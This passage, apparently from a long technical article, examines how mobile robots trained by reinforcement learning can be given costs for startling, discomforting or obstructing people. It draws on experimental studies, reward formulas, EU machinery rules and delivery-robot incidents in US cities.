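Kirschner and colleagues had 29 people sit and answer a quiz on a tablet, which kept their attention off the robot. The robot's arm approached them repeatedly at various speeds, ending between 0 and 25 cm away. Coders then watched the videos for signs of startle or surprise. Their agreement was 0.805, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers used these counts to tabulate how often people reacted at each combination of speed and distance.

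The table can be read in reverse. Someone chooses an acceptable chance of a reaction, in this case 15%, and looks up the fastest speed at each distance that stays within it. As the arm works, its motion generator slows it down whenever it would exceed that speed. The speeds that Kirschner and colleagues used in their validation test fit a straight line, with d in metres and v in metres per second:

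$$v_{\max}(d) = 0.03 + 1.5\,d$$

At 20 cm the speed limit is 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.33 m/s. At 5 cm it is 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.105 m/s, about a third as fast. An arm that follows this limit continuously from 25 cm to 5 cm takes about 0.9 seconds, only about 0.4 seconds longer than if it kept its initial speed of 0.405 m/s.

In the validation test with 11 people, the reaction rate stayed within the 15% target at five of the six distances. At 0 cm it was between 25% and 50%, even though the speed limit there is only 3 cm per second. Slowing the robot further would hardly help, so touching distance needs another remedy, such as having the robot stop short unless the person has asked it to come closer.

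Even the five successes are open to some doubt. At 5 cm, one coder counted reactions in 19% of cases, which is above the target, and agreement between coders fell to 0.65. The sample is also small. If the true chance of a reaction were 24%, approaching 11 people once each would still produce no reactions about one time in twenty.

### The approach nobody expected

Kirschner and colleagues left each person's first, unexpected approach out of the analysis because it caused far more reactions than later ones. Leaving it out makes sense for a factory worker who shares a bench with the same arm every day. In a hospital, many patients and visitors are meeting the robot for the first time, and some will meet it only once, so the table probably underestimates how often the robot would startle them.

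In both experiments by Haney and colleagues, ratings of surprise also fell as the trials went on. Because startle depends on earlier encounters, the designer would have to add their number, n, to the state and measure a separate table for n = 0. But the robot would then have to recognise people it has met before, which creates a privacy problem. It could instead treat everyone as a newcomer, but it would move more slowly than necessary around staff who are used to it.

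The experiment tested one seated task and one arm, so it does not show what happens when a wheeled robot overtakes someone who is walking. At the 0.3 m gap in the corridor, the line would give a limit of 0.48 m/s, but 0.3 m is outside the measured range, and the line has no term for approach from behind. The table records how often people react, but not whether they twitch or lurch hard enough to knock over a drip stand.

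The newer studies of mobile robots measure ratings, muscle activity and movement, not how often people startle at each speed and distance. Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested legged robots in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, but measured stress over whole encounters, which is closer to discomfort than to startle.

### Turning the table into a cost

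With these caveats, a designer could use the speed limit in training straight away. The simplest cost is the amount by which the robot exceeds it:

$$c(s,a) = \max\big(0,\; v - v_{\max}(d)\big)$$

Unlike the usual distance penalty, this cost does not fall when the robot hurries past. Passing someone over a length L at a fixed gap takes L/(vΔt) steps, where Δt is the length of a step, so at any speed above the limit the total is

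$$\frac{L}{v\,\Delta t}\,\big(v - v_{\max}\big) = \frac{L}{\Delta t}\left(1 - \frac{v_{\max}}{v}\right)$$

which grows as v grows. For a one-metre pass at a gap of 0.3 m, with steps of 0.25 seconds and the extrapolated limit of 0.48 m/s, the total is 0 at 0.48 m/s, about 1.3 at 0.7 m/s and about 2.1 at 1 m/s. The robot now has a reason to slow down behind the patient with the drip stand, even though nobody in its simulator ever flinches.

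These totals have no natural meaning, so it is hard to tell whether a CMDP limit of 2 per trip would be strict or lax. A limit would be easier to set if costs were measured in expected reactions. The table's entries can't be used directly as those costs, because they are chances per approach, while the learner adds up costs per step. If the table gives chances of 0.05, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10 over four steps of an approach, the total is 0.42, and dividing the same approach into shorter steps would raise it without startling anyone more.

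One solution is to charge only for increases. Let p be the table's entry for the current speed and distance, and let m be the highest entry so far in this approach, starting at zero. The cost is then

$$c_t = \max(0,\; p_t - m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \max(m_t,\; p_t)$$

The costs of the four steps are now 0.05, 0.07, 0.03 and 0, which add up to 0.15, the chance of a reaction at the worst moment. This ignores discounting and assumes that the worst moment determines the reaction. The designer has to store m in the state for each nearby person, and the robot has to track who is who for a few seconds. In return, a CMDP limit of 0.5 lets the robot cause an average of one reaction every two trips.

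These units also make it easier to judge the 15% target. A robot that makes 40 close approaches a day, each at exactly the permitted speed, would startle or surprise people about six times a day. That may be acceptable in a warehouse but too much on a hospital ward.

### Turning the table into a shield

A shield against startling people needs no units for startle. It would use the robot's speed and its distance from the person, both of which the robot can measure. The motion generator of Kirschner and colleagues already works much like a shield.

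For a robot that makes decisions less often, the shield has to look ahead. A robot driving straight at someone at speed v will be vΔt closer at the end of the step, where the limit is lower. To stay within the limit throughout the step, it needs

$$v \le 0.03 + 1.5\,(d - v\,\Delta t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le \frac{0.03 + 1.5\,d}{1 + 1.5\,\Delta t}$$

With steps of 0.25 seconds and a gap of 25 cm, the highest permitted speed is 0.405 / 1.375, or about 0.29 m/s. Checking only the distance at the start of the step would allow 0.405 m/s.

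The shield cannot protect people the robot has not yet detected. Someone who steps out from behind a curtain may be 20 cm from a robot travelling at 1 m/s, three times the limit at that distance, and the startle will be over before the robot has braked. The designer would have to add a rule that slows the robot near curtains, doorways and blind corners whether or not anyone is there. The higher ratings on the curved path in the virtual warehouse are some evidence that such a rule would be worth adding, but they do not show how slowly the robot should move.

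A shield that checks only speed and distance also does not account for noise. A robot could approach a sleeping patient within the shield's limits and then startle them by beeping. Even a slow approach may startle people who cannot see or hear the robot coming.

### Detecting startle from the body

Another approach is to measure the reaction itself. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a computer can recognise startle and surprise from heart activity, blood flow, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They used recordings of 34 people playing a simulated piloting game. Five minutes in, half of the players heard a 100-decibel noise meant to startle them, while the rest saw the display suddenly switch to reversed video, which was meant to surprise them.

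The method trained a separate classifier on each signal and combined their outputs by voting. It told startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy, and startle from ordinary play with 88.8%. Skin conductance alone reached about 87% on the second task, so a single sensor may be enough. Accuracy fell to 74.9% on the three-way choice between startle, surprise and ordinary play, where guessing would give 33.3%.

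These figures are rough because there were only 17 examples of each kind. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about seven examples when comparing two kinds, so one more mistake would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Every startle came from a noise and every surprise from a change on the screen, so the classifiers may partly have learned to distinguish hearing from seeing. The experiment also didn't involve a robot, and a robot gliding past is a much weaker stimulus than a 100-decibel noise.

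If such a detector is used as a cost signal, most of its alarms could be false, because startles are rare. Suppose one occurs in every 100 stretches of recording, and the detector is right 88.8% of the time whether or not there was a startle. In 100 stretches, it will catch the real startle about 90% of the time but will also raise about 11 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms will be real. If the robot is penalised for every alarm while it is near the wearer, the false alarms in effect penalise it for spending time there. It can reduce that penalty by driving past faster, which is the behaviour the cost was supposed to discourage.

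The signal is also slow. In the study of wearable arms, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues looked for the peak in skin conductance between one and five seconds after each phase of movement began. With steps of 0.25 seconds, the cost would arrive 4 to 20 steps after the action that caused it, when the robot may already be halfway down the corridor. Unless the state records the recent approach, the learner will attribute the cost to whatever the robot is doing by then.

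Most bystanders will not be wearing sensors, but volunteers in an experiment could, and the researchers would know when each approach began, which removes much of the difficulty with timing. A mobile robot could pass the volunteers at various speeds and distances, from in front and from behind, and the data would include each volunteer's first encounter. The resulting table would apply far better to a patient with a drip stand than one made with a robot arm and a tablet quiz.

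## Making people uncomfortable

Unlike startle, discomfort often produces no visible reaction. A patient who dislikes having a robot beside her chair may sit still and say nothing, so neither a camera system nor a person coding the video afterwards would have a reaction to count. Roboticists have mostly measured the distance between robot and person instead, assuming that people feel worse the closer a robot comes.

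### From proxemics to a distance cost

The assumption comes from research on people rather than robots. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who introduced proxemics, divided the space around a person into four concentric zones: intimate, personal, social and public. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) puts the intimate distance at 0.45 m and the personal distance at 1.2 m.

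Roboticists drew these zones around each person on the robot's map and assigned a cost to entering them, so that the path planner would steer around them. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), later models made the zones egg-shaped, because pedestrians value the space in front of them more than the space behind, and some adjusted the zones for age and gender. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly went back to using a circle and penalizing the robot for being inside it.

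Researchers also use the same circle to measure success. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) scores comfort by how long the robot stays within a set radius of a pedestrian, and notes that the right radius depends on location and culture. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) says it also depends on the individual. *RESONATE* (November 2026), a testbed for service robots, still reports the percentage of time spent in each of Hall's zones, but calls the choice of metrics an open problem.

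Researchers don't agree on where the zones end. The proxemics-based reward of August 2026 treats coming within 0.45 m of a person as an intrusion into "personal" space, but the 2023 guidelines call 0.45 m the intimate distance. So a robot that "respects personal space" may keep 0.45 m away in one paper and 1.2 m in another.

### Three newer formulas

The August 2026 reward, from *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, computes the field of discomfort around a person from the distance d:

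$$\varphi(d) = \sum_{k} A_k \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

with one term for each of Hall's zones. The terms have heights A of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, centres μ at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, and widths σ of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m. Their sum falls from 0.56 at 0.2 m to 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.05 at 2.6 m.

The training software adds up the fields of everyone within 5 m, squeezes the result below 1, and takes a weighted average over the robot's surroundings. This gives a cost C for each step, but the reward depends only on how C changes:

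$$r_t = -15\,(C_t - C_{t-1})$$

The robot therefore recovers the penalty for approaching someone when it moves away. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the total for a run is −15 (C_T − C_0), which depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. With the discount of 0.99 used in training, a small part remains, equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 × 15 × C = 0.15 C per step. This cancellation does no harm if the term is only meant to speed up learning. But the paper proposes a constrained version as a next step, and a CMDP limit on these differences would constrain almost nothing, so the limit would have to apply to C itself.

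The averaging weights fall off so slowly (their standard deviation is 3.3 m) that one person's exact distance barely affects C. If the robot moves from 1 m to 0.45 m from a lone person, C rises by roughly 0.002, for a penalty of about 0.03. Moving the same 0.55 m towards the goal earns a reward of 0.55. The term probably works mainly by steering the robot away from crowded areas, and the trained robots did tend to take wide arcs around the edge of the crowd.

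In simulation, this helped by the usual measures. With one of the two networks tested, the share of time the robot spent within 0.45 m of someone fell from 11.1% to 6.6%, while the average trip grew from 11.5 to 12.0 seconds. A version with fields aligned to each pedestrian's direction of movement, closer to the egg-shaped zones, did worse, at 11.7%. The paper attributes this to a rougher learning signal, which made these fields harder to learn from than the circular ones. No people took part, and the paper leaves a study of human preferences to future work.

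The July 2026 penalty, from *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, grows with the robot's speed v:

$$r = -0.15 \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{0.5}\right)\left(1 + \frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

Here d_i is the distance to the centre of pedestrian i. The simulated body has a radius of 0.4 m, so the penalty starts, at the earliest, when the robot is 0.1 m from the body's edge. v_max is the robot's own top speed, which varies in training from 0.2 to 2 m/s. A robot moving at its top speed of 0.2 m/s therefore has its penalty doubled, while one moving at 1 m/s with a top speed of 2 m/s has it multiplied by only 1.5, although a pedestrian would presumably mind the faster robot more.

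The same reward encourages the robot to stand still when someone is within 1.5 m in front of it. At 0.75 m, standing still adds 0.05 per step and the time penalty subtracts 0.02, so a robot parked that far in front of a seated patient gains 0.03 per step. The best trained policy didn't exploit this much, since it ran out of time in only 0.7% of tests. But the paper warns that planners that freeze near people score well on its measure of yielding.

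Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, use a preferred distance instead. Their humanoid earns

$$r = 1.5\,\exp\big(-\alpha\,(d - 1.2)^2\big)$$

per step, which is highest when the robot is exactly 1.2 m from a person. A separate CMDP constraint covers anything closer than 0.8 m. The trouble is on the far side of the peak, where the robot gains by approaching. If α were 1, it would earn 0.06 per step at 3 m and 1.5 at 1.2 m. Someone who walked away from the robot to be rid of it would give it a reason to follow.

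Wang and colleagues also penalise the robot's speed towards the nearest obstacle or person, in direct proportion to that speed. This doesn't favour a slow approach either. If a penalty per step grows as the speed to the power n, the total over a path of length L, with steps of length Δt, is

$$\frac{L}{v\,\Delta t}\, v^{n} = \frac{L}{\Delta t}\, v^{\,n-1}$$

For n = 1, the total penalty is the same at any speed. The robot benefits from slowing down only if the penalty grows faster than its speed. The July factor, 1 + v/v_max, grows more slowly than speed, so the robot still benefits from hurrying.

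Wang and colleagues tested comfort by measuring how long the robot spent between 0.6 and 1.2 m from randomly placed static obstacles, not by having people rate it. The full method averaged 2.2 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for a version without the comfort rewards.

The three formulas give very different results for the patient with the drip stand in the hospital corridor. When the robot overtakes her at a gap of 0.3 m, their centres are 0.85 m apart, so the July penalty is zero. The August reward penalizes the robot slightly and then offsets most of the penalty. The humanoid's 0.8 m constraint rules out the pass, because keeping the robot's centre 0.8 m from both the wall and the patient, who is 0.6 m across, would take 2.2 m, and the corridor is 2 m wide.

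None of the formulas includes noise, gaze, the robot's task or the person's mood. A robot with a whining motor has the same cost as a silent one. A robot behind someone who hasn't noticed it has the same cost as one they can see at the same distance, since the August reward uses only people's positions. A designer could add a noise level or the direction a person is facing if the sensors can measure them. The preferred distance would have to depend on the robot's task, because a robot that hands someone a cup must come within reach. Mood is harder to include, because a laser scan wouldn't show that a patient has just had bad news and may want no robot in the room at any distance.

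### Distance against people's judgements

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked people to rate whole robot runs on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). They then trained a learned metric called SN26 on most of the 4,402 rated runs, and compared it with standard measures on 211 runs they had held back. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation:

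| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Share of run within 0.4 m of a person | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Share of run within 0.8 m of a person | −0.184 | −0.252 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.387 | −0.365 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |

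Minimum distance is useless by Pearson's correlation (first column) but one of the better simple measures by Spearman's (second column). Pearson's measures how well a straight line fits the data, while Spearman's replaces each value with its rank and measures only whether larger distances tend to go with higher ratings.

A few extreme values can make Pearson's and Spearman's correlations differ widely. Suppose five runs have minimum distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 8 m, and ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Pearson's correlation for the first four runs is 0.99. Adding the fifth, in which the robot stays far from everyone and gets an average rating, cuts it to 0.07, because a single straight line now has to fit the point at 8 m as well. Spearman's correlation for all five is still 0.7, because it uses only the order of the values, so 8 m counts only as the largest distance.

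Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the reason is probably something like this. An extra 20 cm matters a lot next to someone and hardly at all across a room. The other measures in the table fit this explanation. Time to collision, which can also be very large, shows a wide gap too. Collisions and shares of time can't get that large, and their figures are similar in both columns. If the software recorded a large placeholder distance for runs with no people, those runs could add to the effect.

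If this is right, a cost that keeps falling with distance across the whole room would be a mistake, and the old threshold penalty has roughly the right shape. The raters' threshold also seems short. Time within 0.4 m predicted their ratings better than time within 0.6 or 0.8 m, which gives little support to a boundary at 1.2 m.

However, the raters were judging how well the robot did its job as well as how it treated the people around it. Collisions with furniture correlate with the ratings as strongly as collisions with people do, and reaching the goal correlates almost as strongly.

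Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, found that distance is moderately informative about how people rate a robot. They recorded a real wheeled robot in eight situations, such as overtaking and crossing, with three controller settings for each. Seventy people then rated the 24 runs for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted to avoid people. Average distance to the closest person and time in the intimate zone were among the best single predictors. This does not contradict the figure of 0.009, because Trepella and colleagues used rank correlations. They kept only correlations stronger than 0.4, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also found a correlation of almost exactly 0.4 when they used ranks.

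Trepella and colleagues also tested whether several measures together could reproduce people's judgements. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the runs into two groups, first by their survey ratings and then by 11 numerical measures. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then tried every possible subset of the measures, and the best scored 0.54. It combined average speed, average distance to the closest person, time in the intimate and personal zones, and a measure of how strongly the robot's presence pushes on pedestrians in a standard crowd model.

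Eleven measures have 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 non-empty subsets, and the best of that many can score well on 24 runs by luck. If the groups are about equal in size, a score of 0.54 means that 21 of the 24 runs fall in matching groups. A grouping made by tossing coins would do at least that well about once in 3,600 tries, but the chance that at least one of 2,047 independent groupings would do so is about 43%. The true risk is lower because the real subsets overlap and so amount to fewer independent tries. Even so, this subset needs to predict the ratings of new runs before anyone relies on it.

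In both studies, the raters watched simple overhead animations of the runs. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the experience of sharing a space with the robot. The overhead view may also favour distance, because distance and speed are most of what a viewer can see from above.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, questioned people who had encountered the robot in person. Thirty-two volunteers walked towards it in a hallway 3.2 m wide, producing 477 usable passes. Two navigation programs drove the robot in some blocks of trials, and human operators secretly drove it by remote control in others. The volunteers believed that the robot was autonomous in every pass.

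Distance affected how comfortable people felt. The program that came closer, to 0.73 m on average, received a median comfort rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the one that stayed 0.99 m away. But people rated the second program less comfortable than an operator who drove faster, at 1.4 m/s, and kept almost the same distance (0.95 m). Half of the ratings for that program were between 3 and 4, and half of those for the operator were between 4 and 5, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

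Jafari and colleagues suspect that smoothness matters, since the volunteers rated the operator's driving as smoother. It is still unclear what makes a movement feel smooth. Total change of heading, a common proxy for smoothness, had almost no correlation with ratings in the SN26 data and did not predict perceived smoothness in the study by Trepella and colleagues. Time to collision, the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which they approach each other, may be a more practical addition. It correlated moderately with comfort in two of the four conditions, and a robot can compute it from its own sensors.

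### Learning a score from ratings

SN26 learns to predict a rater's score for a run, so no one has to choose a formula. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes the run one time step at a time and keeps information from earlier steps. At each step it receives the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to the goal, along with measures such as the distance to the nearest person and whether the robot has hit anything. After the last step it outputs a score from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this score and the rater's.

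The network also receives a numerical description of the task. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues gave each task description to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to rate the task from 0 to 100 on urgency, risk, the right distance from people and seven other qualities, including how far bumping into a human would be justified.

The same run can score differently depending on the robot's task. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues scored 101 simulated paths past people at four speeds. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher because it had detected a fire, the slowest runs scored close to zero and passing near people lowered the score less. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, high speed and close passes lowered the score more. Both changes are sensible, and a fixed distance penalty could not produce them.

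On ordinary test runs, though, context contributes little. The network's average error is 0.160. Removing the urgency inputs raises it only to 0.162, while removing the inputs that record intrusions into people's space raises it to 0.191. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute context's small contribution partly to inconsistent answers from the language model. In the fire and virus examples, SN26 responds plausibly to context, but they had no human ratings to confirm that it responds by the right amount.

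The correlation of 0.797 should also be interpreted with care, because SN26 combines many measures, including most of those in the table, and its training data came from the same raters as its test data. It would be fairer to compare SN26 with a weighted sum of all the measures, fitted to the same ratings, than with any single measure.

The researchers excluded 15 of the 49 raters for not answering all the control questions, which were runs shown to everyone to check consistency. They dropped 12 more for contradicting themselves on repeated questions or for departing too far from the average opinion, which left 22. Removing careless answers is sensible, but excluding people who differ from the average can also remove those who reliably dislike what most people accept, so it may be unclear whose discomfort the score leaves out.

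### Training a robot on the learned score

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that SN26 could also be used to train robots, but they did not try this. The simplest way would be to give the robot its SN26 score as a reward at the end of each run. Learning would be slow because one score per run gives little information about which moment was uncomfortable. And because the score includes success, a robot could make up for crowding someone by arriving promptly. A separate cost signal is meant to prevent that trade-off.

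Optimising a metric also favours runs that the metric overrates. On the control questions, SN26's squared error against the average rating was 0.0053, or a typical error of about 0.07. Suppose a robot could choose among 100 equally good runs whose errors are independent and of that size. The highest score would on average be about 0.18 too high. Training tries far more than 100 runs, and the errors are probably larger on the many runs that are unlike anything the raters saw.

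The policy could also learn to move in ways that look good from above, as the raters saw the robot, without making anyone more comfortable. The animations were silent, so revving the motor in short bursts to follow a neat path doesn't lower the robot's score. The score also depends on the task description, so if a hospital labels every delivery urgent, the score will penalize close passes less on every delivery.

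A metric trained to predict ratings learns what correlates with good ratings, whether or not it causes them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that guides someone through a building. People might stand closer to a robot they consider competent, but the robot would not seem more competent if it moved closer to them.

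Diehl and colleagues instead drew a diagram of which factors influence which, estimated the strengths from 2,964 rated episodes in virtual reality, and used it to find small changes in the robot's movement that should improve its rating. In an online study, the changes raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behaviour by 83%. They changed the behaviour and asked people again, a step SN26 still lacks. But they measured competence rather than comfort, and the result depends on experts having drawn the right diagram.

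The same step would help a robot trained on SN26. Its designers could stop training at intervals, have people rate the robot's latest runs, and retrain the metric on the ratings. Some of the raters should be in the room with the robot.

### Stress in the body

Physiological sensors can help detect discomfort without relying on what people say or on a view from above. Gupta and colleagues had 17 people sit in an apartment while one or two four-legged robots moved around them. A chest patch recorded heart activity and a wristband recorded skin conductance. Each person had eight encounters and watched a five-minute nature video before and after as a relaxed baseline.

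During the encounters, people's skin conductance spiked more often than during the videos and their heartbeat patterns were less complex, both signs of stress. A classifier tested on people it had not been trained on correctly labelled 82.5% of the encounters, but it also labelled 30% of the baseline periods as encounters. The comparison probably overstates the robots' effect because nature videos are calming. Sitting in the same room with neither video nor robot would have been a better baseline.

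Differences between encounters are more useful, because the video doesn't affect them. People were more stressed when the robots travelled through the apartment than when they searched it. Two robots seemed more stressful than one when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but the effect was not significant when they compared each person with themselves. Sitting with someone else made no clear difference to stress.

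Gupta and colleagues suggest that the searching robots may have caused less stress because they spent more time near people, who got used to them. If so, a penalty for every step near a person would discourage the less stressful behaviour. This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers recorded the robots' positions but did not analyse distance. Someone could test it with the published data.

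These measurements summarise whole encounters, so they are too coarse to serve as a cost at each step. They could still help a designer choose between two trained policies by showing which one causes volunteers less stress.

### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will give manufacturers a legal reason to pay attention to stress as well as injury. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it.

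The Regulation's safety requirements mention psychological stress in two places. The section on ergonomics requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible. This doesn't cover a patient in a corridor, because the Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The section on moving parts is more relevant, as it requires measures against both dangerous contact and the psychological stress of interacting with the machine, and these measures must suit situations where people and machines share a space without working together.

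The Regulation sets no limit on stress and no method for measuring it. A manufacturer could cite a distance cost as one of its measures against stress, but that would be weak evidence. In the hallway experiment, the robot kept almost the same distance from people whether a navigation program or a human operator controlled it, yet people were less comfortable with the program.

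## Getting in people's way

If a robot stops in a doorway, on a kerb ramp or on a narrow pavement, someone else may have to wait, squeeze past or turn back. Stopping would solve most of the other problems described so far, because a stationary robot can't drive into anyone and is below any speed limit meant to prevent startle. The July 2026 reward function even rewards it for staying put when someone is close in front of it.

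Where a delivery robot stops can determine whether a wheelchair user gets past. Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots through Seoul for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, and some of the robots were about 0.55 m wide. On a pavement 1.5 m wide, one of these robots leaves 0.95 m free if it stops against the wall, which is enough for a wheelchair 0.7 m wide. If it stops in the middle, it leaves less than 0.5 m on each side, and the wheelchair can't get through. A collision or distance cost is zero in both cases as long as the wheelchair user stays back, even if she gives up and goes home.

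### A full stop in West Hollywood

In September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood, California, when he came up behind a Serve Robotics food delivery robot. He told CBS News, in *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025), that he tried to pass on the right and the robot followed him. When he tried the left, it cut him off, almost hit him and then braked hard, and the scooter and the robot collided.

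Chaney filmed the encounter on his phone. He was not injured, but he said he would have fallen if he had been on the crutches he uses for short distances. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Viral collision of delivery robot and man in mobility scooter*, he was speeding up to get around the robot when it stopped, and his scooter has malfunctioned since. The newspaper dates the collision to 12 September, while CBS News gives the 13th.

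Serve accepted part of the blame. It said that a safety system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state". The company expressed regret and promised improvements. Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* reports that Chaney told Storyful, a video news agency, that the robot also backed into him after the collision. Serve denied that the robot reversed, according to the entertainment site Suggest.

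The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks. Many viewers criticised the company, but others accused Chaney of staging the collision for a lawsuit, and he received death threats. He said he did not want to sue, and asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The county sheriff's department did not investigate, because it saw no crime.

We can score this encounter with the October 2026 reward, regardless of how Serve trains its robots. Each time the robot moved across in front of Chaney, it would have received no penalty unless the gap fell below 0.2 m. The contact would have added a penalty of 0.5, no matter who ran into whom. If Chaney had braked in time and stayed at least 0.2 m away, the robot would have received no penalty at all, even though it would have blocked him just as much.

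The full stop is harder to judge. When a robot can't tell where someone is going, stopping is often sensible, and a shield might well have triggered it. But stopping is only safe if the people behind can stop too. A scooter moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in the second its rider may need to react, so a robot that brakes a metre in front of it makes a collision very likely. Serve Robotics says on its website that its robots recognise wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and will yield or pull off the pavement "rather than requiring anyone to move".

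### Who makes way on the pavement

Collisions like Chaney's attract attention, but more often people quietly avoid the robot. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) analyses about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. The robots, run by Starship, are knee-high and weigh about 35 kg.

People constantly adjusted to the robots. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a robot through. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A window cleaner stopped work and made room for a robot. It slowed down instead of hurrying through as a person would, so the cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a light kick. Pelikan and colleagues describe these adjustments as work people do to "grant passage"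 to the robots.

The robots also stopped for reasons that nobody on the street could see. One braked abruptly as it crossed markings on the ground, and a pedestrian behind it nearly tripped. Pelikan and colleagues point out that a robot's obstacle avoidance can make it an obstacle to other people. Elsewhere, wheelie bins awaiting collection delayed a robot for 30 seconds to over a minute at a time.

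This research describes selected moments in detail without counting them, so it can't show how often people give way. Cheon and Shin's fieldwork suggests that people usually do. They spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul where delivery robots had been running for over a year, and found that people consistently gave way while the robots rarely did. The robots cleared their path by sounding a car horn or playing a recorded voice that asked people to let them by. Cheon and Shin present these findings as partial because their paper is mainly about how to do such fieldwork.

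Pedestrians also make room for one another, but usually both move a little, and each can expect the next person to do the same. A robot that never moves aside leaves people to do all the moving. One such robot is a novelty, but with fifty on the same streets, people would often have to step aside.

### Complaints and replies in 2026

By 2026, who makes way for whom had become a political issue in several US cities. A Chicago resident told MyJoyOnline that he had liked the delivery robots until his family had to dodge one "on the one strip reserved for walking". He started a petition to suspend them, which had more than 4,600 signatures by October, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Starship, which operates in Britain and the US, has responded to such criticism by saying that its robots are polite and careful, and that many people are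 not used to sharing a pavement with one.

At the end of August, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of robots blocking the pavement. The operator, Coco, apologised and told ABC7 that several robots had rerouted simultaneously while leaving their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). An ordinary collision cost might not have discouraged this, because robots that all stop for one another can fill a pavement without touching anyone.

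Incident counts, like collision costs, leave out the times a robot makes someone step aside. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. If the robots had made ten people step aside in every mile, that would have been nearly 300,000 sidesteps, and probably none would have counted as an incident. One man reported that he had tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

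Complaints are rare in Santa Monica, where Coco has 50 to 100 robots. The official in charge told Next City, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that someone occasionally reports a robot for treating them "brusquely". That could mean the robots rarely get in people's way, or that few people complain to the city when they have to step aside.

Some of the new rules deal with obstruction directly. West Hollywood's latest contract with Serve and Coco includes penalties for violating the Americans with Disabilities Act. A co-founder of another operator, Robot.com, says robots should stay off any pavement too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair, though he wouldn't name a minimum width. In Glendale, California, a councillor described a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and the council considered a temporary ban. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and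 Flock Cameras* that by September the council had instead approved a one-year trial with up to 60 robots. One supporter of the trial wanted the companies to respond faster when a robot breaks down.

Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to give way to people, according to the Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. The professor, Carolyn Marvin, was protesting mainly about the loss of delivery jobs, and estimates that she usually holds a robot up for 10 to 15 minutes. An operator can easily find that kind of delay in the robot's log, but finding out how long a robot has held up a person takes more work.

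### Delay and detour

Delay is the extra time someone takes to get where they were going, and detour is the extra distance. Both compare what the person did with a reference behaviour, meaning what they would have done without the robot's interference:

$$\text{delay} = T_{\text{actual}} - T_{\text{reference}}, \qquad \text{detour} = L_{\text{actual}} - L_{\text{reference}}$$

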